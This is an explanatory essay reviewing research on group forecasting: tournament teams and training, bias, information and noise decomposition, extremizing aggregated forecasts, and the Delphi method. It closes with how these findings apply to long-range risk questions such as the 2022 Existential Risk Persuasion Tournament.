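Forecasters in the tournament could choose which questions to answer and when, so someone who picked easy questions, or waited until the answer was nearly obvious, could score well without any special ability. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Hauenstein et al., 2024) reanalysed the first two years with a statistical model designed to separate ability from these choices. With this adjustment, the effects of teams and training on ability shrank or disappeared, and in some cases reversed.

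Mellers, in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, replies that knowing which questions to answer, and when, is part of being a good forecaster. She has proposed an experiment with her critics in which everyone would answer the same questions in the same period. The original analysis partly allowed for the problem by comparing each score with others on the same question, and the benefit of teams remained after Mellers and colleagues controlled for the date of the first forecast and the number of revisions.

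Which side is right depends partly on what an organiser wants. If teams help because members prompt one another to update when news breaks, the improvement is still useful to an intelligence agency. Timely updating helps much less on a question about human extinction, because there may be no decisive news for decades. The sceptics' objection therefore weakens the case for teams more on unprecedented events than on next month's elections.

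### Teams of the best forecasters

Ordinary teams had a smaller advantage in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018), a study of 982 people from the second and third years. Teams of 12 to 15 did slightly better than individuals on average, and the teams of top performers did far better than both.

To separate the effect of joining a top team from the skill of its members, Horowitz and colleagues compared people who had narrowly qualified for an invitation with people who had narrowly missed one. The two groups had almost the same scores the previous year, so luck largely decided who qualified. The invitation improved the next year's accuracy by about 0.27 standard deviations. This estimate includes everyone eligible for an invitation, even those who declined, so it probably understates the effect of joining.

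Forecasters invited onto the top teams received several things at once, including a flattering title, training and excellent teammates. Horowitz and colleagues say that their method cannot show why these teams did better, and that in this setting it may not be possible to separate the effect of having more information from that of analysing it better. They also studied forecasters' written explanations and found that more cooperative teams were more accurate, as were teams whose members reasoned explicitly about probabilities.

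Some features of these teams made blind deference less likely. Members usually wrote under usernames, had no appointed leader and could disagree with the team by entering a different forecast. They could also see one another's accuracy on past questions, which gave them good grounds for choosing whom to follow. A panel forecasting an unprecedented event can also use usernames, but it has no record of its members' accuracy on comparable events.

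In the project's fourth year, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024, *Crowd Prediction Systems*) compared teams with prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and the price serves as the crowd's probability. They tested each system with a small crowd of elite forecasters and with a non-elite crowd about three times as large. The two systems were statistically tied, but the elite crowds beat the larger ones in both, by much more than the difference between the systems. These results measure the crowd's combined forecast, which is closer to what an organiser cares about than individual scores. They suggest that choosing the right people matters more than whether those people work in teams or trade in markets.

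### Bias, information and noise

Team members may score better because they know more, because they no longer err in the same direction, or because their forecasts vary less at random. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, built a statistical model to separate these possibilities. They illustrate it with forecasts of whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads, where the correct forecast without any evidence is 25%.

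- **Bias** is a systematic lean. Somebody who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is always too high.
- **Information** makes forecasts vary along with the outcome. Somebody who has seen the first toss will say 0% after tails and 50% after heads.
- **Noise** makes forecasts vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Somebody who has seen an irrelevant toss, and mistakes it for the first of the two, will also say 0% or 50%.

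For real events, the model replaces the coins with a hidden score, Z, which adds up all the evidence for and against the event. Z follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the event happens if Z is above zero. Each forecaster has an imperfect reading of Z. In the model:

- bias (μ) is how far the readings lie above or below Z on average;
- information (γ) is the covariance between a reading and Z, from 0 for somebody who knows nothing to 1 for somebody who knows everything;
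- noise (δ) is the rest of the reading's variance, which has nothing to do with Z.

Forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise, so they take the reading at face value and report the probability Φ(reading / √(1 − γ)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. With forecasts and outcomes for many questions, a researcher can estimate all three quantities for a group, but not for a single forecast.

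Satopää and colleagues applied the model to questions that were open for at most 180 days and worded so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. Such changes happened about 19% of the time. The table shows their estimates 30 days before each question resolved, with Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Bias | Information | Noise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, alone | 0.51 | 0.21 | 1.07 | 0.22 |
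| Untrained, in teams | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Trained, alone | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Trained, in teams | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Superforecasters | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Teams improved on all three. With no information and no noise, bias would have led trained forecasters working alone to put the chance of change at about 32%, and those in teams at about 28%, when the true rate was 19%. Nearly everyone expected too much change, and averaging can't cancel that error.

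Less noise accounted for the largest part of teams' improvement over solo forecasters. Satopää and colleagues divided the improvement among noise, bias and information, averaging over every order in which the three could change because their effects interact. Among trained people, working in teams rather than alone lowered Brier scores by 8.1% through less noise, 6.0% through less bias and 3.8% through more information. Among untrained people, the figures were 8.3%, 3.7% and 2.0%.

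Satopää and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the last 60 days before the outcome and found that lower noise accounted for almost half of the trained teams' advantage throughout. Teams reduced bias more early in this period and added more information near the end, when there was more news to share.

An organiser who averages forecasts gets much of the noise reduction that teams provide without forming teams. In a follow-up study, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, and that it had less noise left to remove when the crowd's members belonged to one team. Averaging cannot supply teams' gains from lower bias and better information, which together come to roughly 6% of the Brier score for untrained people and 10% for trained ones. These figures are rough because the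 value of each improvement depends on the others. They suggest that an organiser who already averages should expect a smaller benefit from teams than the individual scores imply.

A larger problem for forecasts of unprecedented events is that "long range" here means 60 days. Teams gained information mainly as the deadline approached and articles accumulated, but a panel forecasting the next century has no comparable information to share. Reducing noise would still help such a panel, but reducing bias requires some idea of the true rate.

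About ten days before questions closed, superforecasters' average forecast fell below the actual rate of change, while that of ordinary trained teams stayed above it. Satopää and colleagues suspect, but cannot confirm, that the leaderboard caused this bias. Like a prize for the best forecast, a leaderboard rewards people who enter 0.5% when they believe 5%.

### Does the model measure correlation between forecasters?

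Alongside bias, information and noise, the BIN model estimates how closely the readings of two people in the same group move together, and how closely readings in different groups do. Satopää and colleagues include these quantities for completeness and do not use them to explain why teams do better. According to the documentation for BINtools, the software for fitting the model, the dependence may come from shared information, shared noise or both, so the estimates cannot identify its cause.

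The estimates could still be useful for studying herding. Two people can't share more valid information than either of them has, so if the dependence within a team were larger than its information figure, that would suggest shared noise. A smaller dependence would be inconclusive, because it could come from pooled evidence or from a rumour that everyone believed.

### When teammates are wrong together

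*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) measures shared mistakes more directly. The paper is mainly about AI systems that work in teams, but it also reanalyses the Good Judgment Project's records, covering 6,608 forecasters and 497 resolved questions. Beaumaster and Schrater scored each forecaster as right or wrong on each question, and found that any three forecasters were all wrong 2.7 times as often as three independent people of the same accuracy would have been.

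Forecasters can all be wrong together more often than independent errors would predict, even without herding, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose three people forecast without talking to each other or reading the same articles. Half the questions are easy, and each person is wrong on 5% of them. The other half are hard, and each person is wrong on 35%. Each person is therefore wrong on 20% of questions overall. If their errors were independent across all the questions, all three would be wrong on 0.8% of them. Instead, all three are wrong on 4.3% of the hard questions and almost none of the easy ones, or 2.15% overall, which is 2.7 times as often.

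Beaumaster and Schrater therefore built a model that allows for the difficulty of each question and the accuracy of each forecaster, and looked for shared errors beyond that. The results were:

| Forecasters compared | How often they were wrong together, relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Pairs with the same training, against pairs with different training | 1.00 times (95% interval 0.996 to 1.006) |
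| Pairs on the same team, against pairs from different teams of the same year | 1.15 times (1.11 to 1.20) |
| Groups of three on the same team, against groups of three from different teams of the same year | 1.21 times (1.11 to 1.41) |

The team comparison covered 1,894 forecasters in 281 teams. Teammates shared only a few more errors than forecasters from different teams. In the example with easy and hard questions, two people from different teams would both be wrong on about 6.3% of questions and two teammates on about 7.2%, compared with 4% if errors were independent across all questions. Variation in question difficulty therefore adds more than twice as much joint error as team membership does.

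The extra error is not evidence that teammates herded, because pooling evidence also makes errors more alike, as it did for the dam engineers. To tell herding from pooling, Beaumaster and Schrater would have needed to know what each person had seen before and after talking.

The data also call for caution because team membership may not have been random, as Beaumaster and Schrater point out. People on the same team may resemble one another in ways the model misses, and the superforecaster teams are an obvious example. Beaumaster and Schrater also chose their analyses of human forecasters after seeing the data, although they had announced most of their tests on AI in advance.

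More surprisingly, people who took the same forecasting course didn't make the same mistakes, although underwriters who learn from the same seniors tend to agree whether or not they are right. The course taught general habits, such as looking for a reference class, without recommending any particular class or model. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that the training, which took less than an hour, improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over the four years. So a method can apparently improve forecasts without making their errors more alike, though ten years in the same academic discipline, with its favourite theories, could well have a different effect.

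Accurate forecasters also tended to be wrong on the same questions. Among the most accurate tenth, all three members of a group were wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with the 0.15% expected if their errors were independent. Good forecasters avoid many of the errors that differ from person to person, so their remaining errors are mostly on events that surprised everyone.

Counting forecasts as right or wrong also makes the method unsuitable for rare events. If one person says 1% and another says 20%, and the event happens, the method counts both as wrong, although the second gave it twenty times the probability. On a question about human extinction, it would count almost all forecasters as wrong if extinction happened and right if it didn't, whatever had caused their agreement.

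### Extremizing

If teams pool their evidence while solo forecasters keep theirs to themselves, an organiser should combine their forecasts differently. The usual tool is extremizing, which moves an average further from 50%. A common formula, for an average probability p, is:

extremized forecast = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

When a is 1, the forecast stays the same, and larger values of a push it closer to 0% or 100%.

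The right value of a depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Suppose four inspectors assess a dam that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, using tests that are right 70% of the time, and every test comes out "safe".

| What each inspector has seen | Each inspector's forecast | Forecast if they pooled everything | Value of a that gives the pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same single test | 70% | 70% | 1 |
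| One shared test and one of their own | 84.5% | 98.6% | 2.5 |
| One test of their own | 70% | 96.7% | 4 |

In each row, *a* is the number of different tests in the group divided by the number each inspector has seen. An organiser who knew the right value of *a* could therefore work out how much private evidence the group had.

Averages also need extremizing for a reason unrelated to private evidence. Probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so random errors in a forecast near either end mostly push it towards the middle. Satopää and colleagues found in their follow-up that converting forecasts to the bell-curve scale before averaging removes most of this distortion.

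Extremizing worked well in the tournament. The Good Judgment Project's best method gave more weight to some forecasters than others, discounted old forecasts and then extremized the result. But Satopää (2014) criticised extremizing as an ad hoc repair that takes an average suited to one theory of why people disagree, then distorts it because the theory was wrong.

### Do teams need less of it?

In the follow-up study, Satopää and colleagues tested this by assembling crowds of ten people from the tournament records, ranging from ten members of the same team to ten people who had worked alone. They then compared several averages with the regularized Bayesian aggregator, a more elaborate method that estimates how much of the forecasters' disagreement reflects private evidence and extremizes accordingly.

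This method did best when the crowd members had worked alone. When almost all of them came from the same team, it did worse than a plain average on the bell-curve scale. Satopää and colleagues explain that people who can talk to one another have little private evidence left, so their remaining disagreement is mostly noise. The method treats some of that noise as evidence and moves the forecast too far. This supports the idea that team forecasts need less extremizing, but the result reflects the accuracy of one method and does not measure the ideal value of a for each group.

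The finding alone doesn't show that teams pooled their evidence. If teammates had merely copied their most confident member, their private evidence would also be missing from their disagreements, and extremizing would go wrong in the same way. But team members were also estimated to have more information about the outcomes than solo forecasters, at 0.32 versus 0.21 among untrained people and 0.45 versus 0.31 among trained ones. Copying a random colleague would not produce that difference. Some of it may have come from searching harder, and following the best-informed colleague could also contribute, but more information with less useful disagreement is roughly what pooling should produce.

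For unprecedented events, extremizing has a more serious weakness than its dependence on overlap. The usual formula moves forecasts away from 50%, which makes sense only if the forecasters all started at 50%. With a equal to 2, it turns an average of 5% into 0.28%. But if the forecasters all started at 1% and found separate reasons to go up to 5%, their combined evidence would justify a figure well above 5%, and the formula would move the forecast in the wrong direction.

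The correction is to measure everything from the starting point. On the log-odds scale, where the log-odds of p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), the rule becomes:

new log-odds = starting log-odds + a × (average log-odds − starting log-odds)

The project did not routinely record its forecasters' starting probabilities, so Satopää and colleagues used 50% as a default. This did little harm on questions about the next few months. But a panel on human extinction would have no agreed starting point, and the organiser might not know whether a 5% average should go up or down. Organisers also usually choose the extremising factor, a, by finding which value would have worked best on past questions, but there are no past questions of this kind.

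### Social scientists in teams

Good data and professional expertise do not guarantee that teams will forecast accurately. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023) reports on two tournaments run by the Forecasting Collaborative, a large network of social scientists. Teams forecast social trends, including life satisfaction, political polarization, and racial and gender bias. In the first tournament, 86 teams received historical data and submitted monthly forecasts for the following year. Six months later, 120 teams took part in the second tournament with new data.

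On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as one that assumes next month will look like this one, or the combined forecasts of a sample of the general public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject, came from several disciplines, relied on past data and used simpler models.

This study can't show whether working in teams helped, because the scientists were not randomly assigned to work alone or together. It does show the limits of shared training and knowledge. Its best advice was to stay close to past data, which are missing for an unprecedented event. A group of experts forecasting such an event would have to rely on theory, which gave the scientists in this study little advantage.

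### Questions with and without a base rate

The most useful comparison for unprecedented events would be between tournament questions with a good base rate and those without one, to see whether teams help more or share more errors on one kind than the other. The main analyses do not make this comparison. Mellers and colleagues report results by training, contact and time, and Beaumaster and Schrater account for each question's difficulty but do not examine what made it difficult.

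Satopää and colleagues, by contrast, treat all their questions as one reference class, changes to the status quo within a few months. They argue that this makes it possible to study apparently unique events. A single forecast of 70% could be biased or just unlucky, but patterns can be measured across hundreds of different events. Their model depends on this grouping because they define bias as the distance from the overall rate of change.

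That argument is convincing for the questions in the tournament. Even for events that may have looked unique, forecasters could usually find something to count, such as how often the UN Security Council had imposed arms embargoes or how many African countries had dictators. The questions also closed soon enough for people to learn from their scores. Neither is true of a halt of the Gulf Stream or a takeover by AI, and placing those in the class of "changes to the status quo" would give them an indefensible starting probability of 19%.

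A future tournament could fill part of this gap with little extra work. Mellers's proposed experiment already fixes the questions and dates and randomly assigns people to teams. If its organisers also rated each question in advance for how easily a forecaster could find comparable past cases, they could measure whether the benefits of teams weaken as such cases become scarcer. The trend would then be measured rather than assumed, though only for events that resolve within a year or so.

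## Delphi studies: anonymous rounds of expert estimates

Members of tournament teams can talk freely, so researchers have to work out afterwards how much they pooled information and how much they deferred to each other. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s and 1960s, panellists communicate only through an organiser. Organisers often use the method for questions whose outcomes are decades away, so it matters whether the rounds make a panel more accurate or only make its members' estimates more alike.

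### The procedure

A typical study has four steps:

1. The organiser sends every panellist the same questionnaire. Panellists answer alone, and nobody knows who gave which answer.
2. The organiser summarises the answers, usually as a median and two quartiles (the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarter), sometimes with the panellists' reasons.
3. Panellists read the summary and may change their answers.
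4. The organiser repeats steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing much, which usually takes three or four rounds. The median of the last round becomes the panel's answer.

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) explains which weakness of meetings each feature is meant to reduce. The last column below gives a form of each weakness that can remain.

| Feature | Problem in meetings | What can remain |
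|---|---|---|
| Anonymous answers | The most talkative person sways the others, though talkativeness has little to do with knowledge | Panellists can still follow the majority |
| Summarised feedback | Much of the talk serves members' own interests and not the question | The organiser decides what everyone reads |
| A median as the group's answer | Members feel pressure to agree | Everyone sees the same number to move towards |

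The private first round keeps experts from anchoring on a colleague's first estimate, and it gives the organiser a set of forecasts made before the experts have had any contact.

Anonymity should remove most herding to protect reputations, because nobody can look foolish in front of colleagues. It does less to stop panellists from trusting the group's estimate too much. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, reviewed research in social psychology and concluded that Delphi panels still face pressure towards consensus. For example, a panellist's stated confidence may signal status rather than knowledge.

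### Dalkey's experiments

In 1968, Dalkey and his colleagues tested the method on students, most of them from the University of California, Los Angeles, in groups of 11 to 30. The students answered almanac questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. They didn't know the answers but could make an informed guess. Their answers to a single question often differed by a factor of 10,000, so Dalkey measured errors as ratios, on a logarithmic scale.

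After seeing the median and quartiles, the students gave answers that were much closer together. The groups' medians became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80. Chance alone would seldom produce a split that uneven, so accuracy probably did improve, but by less than the answers converged.

Answering a second time without feedback did not help. In two groups that answered twice without seeing anyone else's answers, the medians improved on 13 questions and got worse on 16. The medians of a comparison group that saw feedback improved on eight questions and got worse on five, but these numbers are too small to settle much. When one of the first two groups later received feedback, its medians improved on six questions and got worse on six.

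Dalkey also examined whether agreement is a sign of accuracy. On single questions, the spread of the first answers was a poor guide to the median's error, with a correlation of only 0.26 between the two. When he grouped questions with similar spreads, the average error rose in a straight line as the spread increased. Wide disagreement is therefore a useful warning over many questions but a weak one on any single question. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, found that the spread was a significantly better guide for short-range predictions than for almanac questions.

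The errors of Dalkey's groups were also larger than the spread of their answers could explain. If 14 people's answers scattered independently around the truth, their median would typically miss by about a quarter of the spread. These groups missed by more, so their errors had a shared part that averaging couldn't remove. Some of this mismatch may have come from asking for single numbers. When students gave ranges instead, the combined distribution was about three times as wide as the spread of their single answers, which would account for nearly all of the extra error.

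Feedback made agreement a worse guide to accuracy. Second-round groups had larger errors than first-round groups with the same spread, because feedback had narrowed the spread of the students' estimates more than it had reduced their error. Dalkey thought the students had converged too much. Readers who see only a panel's final range and treat it as a margin of error will therefore be overconfident.

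### The theory of errors

Dalkey explained the improvement by dividing each group into "holdouts", who kept their first answer, and "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts tended to start closer to the truth. If the swingers move towards the group's average, the average moves towards the holdouts, and so towards the truth. This explanation is known as the theory of errors.

Suppose ten experts estimate how high the water would rise in a town if the dam above it failed. Four of them know the valley well and say 6 metres on average, while the other six say 10, so the panel's average is 8.4. After seeing that figure, the six move halfway towards it, to 9.2, and the four don't move. The new average is 7.92, which means one round has raised the four experts' weight in the average from 40% to 52%. If the rounds went on like this, the panel's average would eventually settle at the four experts'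 average of 6 metres.

That improves the estimate if the true figure is 5 metres and worsens it if the figure is 11. The group's estimate moves toward the experts who don't change theirs, whether they have good evidence, have anchored on their own first number, or didn't read the feedback. The theory therefore depends on the experts who keep their estimates knowing more, on average, than those who change them.

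The mechanism is also weaker for a median, which most Delphi studies report. If everyone moves towards the median without crossing it, the median does not change.

Dalkey's data partly support the theory. Students' distance from the median was the main influence on whether and how far they moved. But among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth moved more. Suppose the median is 100, the truth is 120, and two students answer 150 and 67, so both are off the median by a factor of about 1.5. The student who said 150 is nearer the truth and would tend to move less. Dalkey described two forces, of which the pull of the median was much stronger. The weaker one suggests that students had some sense of how good their own answers were, though he could not explain how it worked.

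Holdouts cannot account for the whole improvement. The full group was more accurate than its holdouts on 94 questions in the first round and on 125 in the second. This would not have happened if the swingers had only moved toward the average, so they must have used some knowledge of their own when they revised.

Whenever Dalkey selected the students who rated their own answers highest, they were no more accurate than the full group. However, groups made smaller errors on questions where their average self-rating was high. An organiser could therefore use self-ratings to find the questions a panel knows least about, but not to choose which members to follow.

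The theory also assumes that a minority of the panel is better informed. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, reviewed studies in which experts and laypeople gave indistinguishable forecasts of social change. If the same is true of a panel forecasting an unprecedented event, the holdouts may be no better informed than the people moving towards them.

### Convergence without evidence

RAND, which developed Delphi, also published the best-known attack on it, a report by Sackman. He argued that the method produces "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Only the first round collects independent opinions, because after that everyone has seen the median and knows that the organiser will present it as the best estimate. Panellists who still disagree by the third or fourth round may give in to spare everyone another tedious questionnaire.

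He compared Delphi with an experiment that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif published in 1936. People in a dark room watched a fixed point of light, which seems to drift when nothing else is visible. When they judged alone how far it had moved, their answers differed widely. When they judged in groups of two or three and heard one another's answers, they converged on a common figure within three sessions. The light had not moved, so nobody had any evidence to pool. Convergence without evidence can't fully explain Delphi's results, since Dalkey's medians did improve. But Dalkey's students knew something about the subjects of his questions, such as Africa and telephones, and a panel forecasting an event with no past cases may be in a position closer to that of Sherif's subjects.

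Tolon (2005), in *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, gave panellists false feedback. They all had a background in mathematics and were well qualified for their task, which was to estimate the areas of irregular shapes. Most moved towards the false group answer. Further rounds strengthened the effect, and most panellists became more confident. It is sensible to give some weight to equally able colleagues, so the first move may not have been herding in the strict sense. The later moves are harder to defend, because a group figure that has already influenced everyone is not new evidence in the next round.

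A panel can also seem to converge when nobody has changed their mind. Belton, Wright and colleagues note in *Delphi with feedback of rationales* that panellists with dissenting views are more likely to drop out. Suppose 14 panellists put the chance of an event at 5% and six put it at 20%, for an average of 9.5%. If four of the six leave before the next round, the average falls to 6.9% and the panel looks more united.

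Some Delphi panelists may change their answer without changing their opinion. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer ran four rounds in which a class of transport planners rated nine planning goals. Those who moved to the most common rating were less satisfied with the process and had more trouble exchanging ideas through the feedback. Scheibe and colleagues suggest that anonymity may encourage people to give in "only on paper" and keep their original views.

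Scheibe and colleagues proposed that organisers stop when the answers are stable, whether or not the panel agrees. The organiser compares how many people chose each rating in two successive rounds and works out the smallest number who must have switched. For one goal, this was six of the 21 planners (29%) between the first two rounds and two (10%) between the next two. Some switching is normal, so they treated anything under 15% as stable. Under this rule, a panel that remains split, with some members at 1% and others at 20%, has produced a result, and the organiser should report both figures.

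### Whether the rounds improve accuracy

Delphi's early supporters compared it mainly with meetings. Dalkey had two groups of five graduate students answer 20 questions, half by each method, and the Delphi questionnaires gave the better answer on 13. If the two methods were equally good, Delphi would do at least that well about one time in eight. In Campbell's 1966 dissertation, Delphi groups forecast 16 economic indicators and did better than ordinary groups on 13 and worse on two. Sackman objected that Campbell's ordinary groups had no leader and had to follow a fixed timetable, and that the indicators partly moved together, so they were not 16 independent tests. He also cited a 1970 study by Farquhar in which face-to-face groups were consistently better at a complex software estimate.

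Later evidence is more favourable. According to *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, a review of the experiments, Delphi groups beat statistical groups, whose members' separate answers are combined, in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, they won in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. These counts also don't measure the size of the gains, which were small in Dalkey's experiments. The review warns against generalising from these studies, because the laboratory versions differ from the original method in the panellists' expertise and the feedback they get.

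Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, tested whether individual panellists who change their minds become more accurate or only more like the others. In 2018, 252 people recruited online answered ten yes-or-no questions about coming events, such as whether China and the United States would resume trade talks. They gave a reason for each answer, then read between 6 and 18 other people's answers and reasons, and could revise their own. The answers they read were always two to one against theirs. An earlier study took a similar approach with people forecasting Australian rules football.

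Participants changed at most a little over one answer in ten. Changes for the better and for the worse were about equally common, so accuracy did not improve overall. Neither the number of answers people saw nor the variety of reasons affected accuracy.

This result partly supports the theory of errors, even though switching did not improve accuracy overall. On eight of the ten questions, most people had started with the right answer, and on the other two they were evenly split. Suppose 65 people in 100 start right and 35 start wrong, and five of each switch. Then 14% of the wrong answers have changed and only 8% of the right ones. People who were wrong must therefore have been more willing to switch, as the theory predicts. Overall accuracy did not improve because the experiment also showed everyone who was right a majority against them, which would seldom happen in an ordinary panel. Participants'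 stated confidence did not predict who would switch, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps that the reasons given for the right answers were better.

### Feedback of numbers and of reasons

If reasons are what move people in the right direction, organisers should circulate the reasons along with the numbers. When the ten engineers assessing the dam all adopted their average forecast, its error variance was three times what it would have been if they had pooled their simulations. Engineers could work out the pooled answer from the average alone if they knew exactly how the others had weighed the report, but real panellists rarely know that.

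Sharing reasons did not improve accuracy in early experiments. Dalkey asked students to explain any second-round answer that fell outside the middle half of the group's first-round answers, and he circulated a summary of their reasons before the third round. Their group did no better than one that saw only numbers. In an earlier experiment that also included reasons, the answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse after that.

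A reason may be only another opinion, however. Dalkey doubted that "piling opinion on opinion" would help much, but he thought hard information might. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) tested this in *The Delphi Method, IV* by adding a relevant fact to the usual feedback of median and quartiles. Groups that saw the fact changed more answers, and their accuracy improved significantly. The same experiments tested Dalkey's idea of weakening the pull of the median by telling each student only where their own answer ranked in the group. This did no better than the usual feedback.

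An organiser could therefore ask panellists for the evidence behind their estimates, such as a data set or a past case that others may have missed. The answers would also show whether ten matching estimates came from ten sources or from one. For an unprecedented event, panellists may have few such facts to offer, so the feedback would consist mostly of arguments.

Written reasons take time to read, which limits the size of a panel. Belton and colleagues used the same 252 participants to test how many reasons people can handle. The median score on a standard workload scale from 0 to 100 was 53, about the same as for ordinary computer tasks, and it did not rise significantly with group size, up to 19 members. This may not hold for longer questionnaires. Sackman answered a 207-item Delphi questionnaire in 65 minutes, an average of 19 seconds per forecast, and told its organiser that he had no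 confidence in such judgments. Dalkey's students made their smallest errors with about 30 seconds per question, but they were answering almanac questions, and he warned against applying the result to complex forecasts.

### Private estimates before and after discussion

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") combines Delphi's private estimates with discussion. Participants research the question and estimate alone, then see one another's anonymous estimates and discuss why they differ. Each then makes a second private estimate, and the organiser averages the second estimates. Nobody has to agree in front of the others, and the organiser can see how much each person's estimate changed. In the first year of the IARPA tournament, researchers had seven groups of 6 to 10 people, four in Australia and three in the United States, use a Delphi-style procedure.

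Dalkey had tried a similar sequence. In one experiment, 23 students estimated alone, revised after seeing the group's median and quartiles, discussed the questions in groups of two or three, and then estimated alone again. He had warned them about dominant members and pressure to conform. The results for the median of all 23 students on 20 questions were:

| Step | More accurate | Same | Less accurate |
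|---|---|---|---|
| After numerical feedback | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| After discussion | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| From first to last estimate | 11 | 0 | 9 |

The discussions changed more answers than the feedback did, but made them worse almost as often as better. Campbell's results suggest that the order of feedback and discussion may matter. His Delphi groups met after their rounds to discuss nine forecasts, and seven got worse. The groups that had been talking informally all along improved six of their nine. The samples are very small, and Campbell's discussions ended in a consensus answer, which the IDEA protocol avoids. But the results do fit the idea that talking helps less once people have exchanged most of what they know.

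When experts forecast an unprecedented event, no outcome can show whether the discussion helped. The organiser could ask each expert to name any new fact that changed their second estimate. If the estimates moved closer together and nobody could name such a fact, herding would be a more likely explanation than pooled information.

### Looking back at old forecasts

Some long-range Delphi forecasts are now old enough to check. In 1964, RAND published a study in which 82 experts considered the future of medicine, automation, space travel and other subjects. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, lists some correct predictions, including artificial organs, oral contraception and automatic translation. Other predictions were far off. The panel expected a world population of 8 billion by 2100, but there were already 7.8 billion people in 2020. One panellist expected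 people to control gravity, and the researchers were surprised that the others did not reject the idea.

In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling asked the contributors to another forecast, from 1969, to review their predictions with hindsight. The predictions had been too optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

Both reviews cast doubt on long-range panels, but neither measures calibration, and a list of memorable hits and misses depends on what the writer remembers. A better check would include every event for which a panel gave a median date and count how many had happened by that date. If the panel was well calibrated, about half should have. With about 100 events, a count far from 50 would suggest that the panel's dates were systematically too early or too late. However, events that depend on the same technology would tend to arrive early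 or late together, which could also move the count away from 50.

To learn whether the rounds improved the estimates, a researcher would also need the first-round answers, to compare the first and last medians with the actual date. Sackman found that most Delphi researchers did not publish the spread of first-round answers, so this comparison may no longer be possible for many old studies.

### Delphi studies on AI

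Recent Delphi studies on AI collect more detailed answers but do not establish whether those answers are accurate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes three rounds with 272 experts between September and November 2025. The experts rated vulnerability and responsibility on five-point scales. For the severity of each risk, they divided probability among five categories, because choosing a single category would have hidden their uncertainty. Between rounds, they saw histograms of everyone's answers, which show minority views that a median would hide, and read other experts' anonymous reasons, along with summaries.

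The study did not check the experts' convergence against any outcome. The vulnerability ratings could not be checked this way, because no event can show that someone was "highly" rather than "moderately" vulnerable. The severity probabilities could be scored in principle if someone later judged which category each risk had reached. In the second and third rounds, the questionnaire contained each expert's earlier answers. This saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged, so an unchanged rating could reflect conviction, anchoring or haste.

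Organisers of Delphi studies could add a few questions that will resolve within a year or two and check whether the first or last medians were closer to the outcomes. The 2022 tournament on risks to humanity included some short-range questions, though its participants argued directly with one another in teams. More accurate final medians on such questions would not show that the panel's long-range answers are accurate, but less accurate ones would be a reason to publish the first-round answers as well.

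*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a "Policy Delphi", a variant meant to bring out disagreement. In two rounds in mid-2024, 29 European experts judged how feasible, desirable and important various ideas for governing AI were. The first round was used to find the issues on which they disagreed most. The study did not compare any convergence in their judgments with an outcome. Feasibility could be checked later, at least for measures that a government tries to adopt, but no event could show whether the experts were right about what is desirable.

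## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament paid people with opposing views to argue with one another about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, whereas a Delphi study keeps panellists apart. It ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes two groups of participants with different qualifications. The 80 superforecasters had an excellent record on questions that resolved within about two years. The 89 experts worked on the threats themselves, typically in universities, laboratories or think tanks.

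About 42% of the experts said they had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good and treats human extinction as a major concern. Only 9% of the superforecasters said they had. People in the same social circles share evidence, and probably habits of reasoning, before they join a team.

### The four stages

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, sets out how the tournament worked:

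1. Everyone submitted forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined online teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. After discussion, people could submit new forecasts.
3. The organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team. The merged teams debated the questions, and members could revise again.
4. Participants saw the forecasts and discussions of other teams and could revise one last time.

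The records from each stage show how far people moved their forecasts after talking with others of their own type, and how far they moved them after talking with the other type. Few studies of long-range questions allow this comparison. But everyone went through the same stages, so the records can't show how far people would have moved without discussion, after a few months of following the news and reconsidering.

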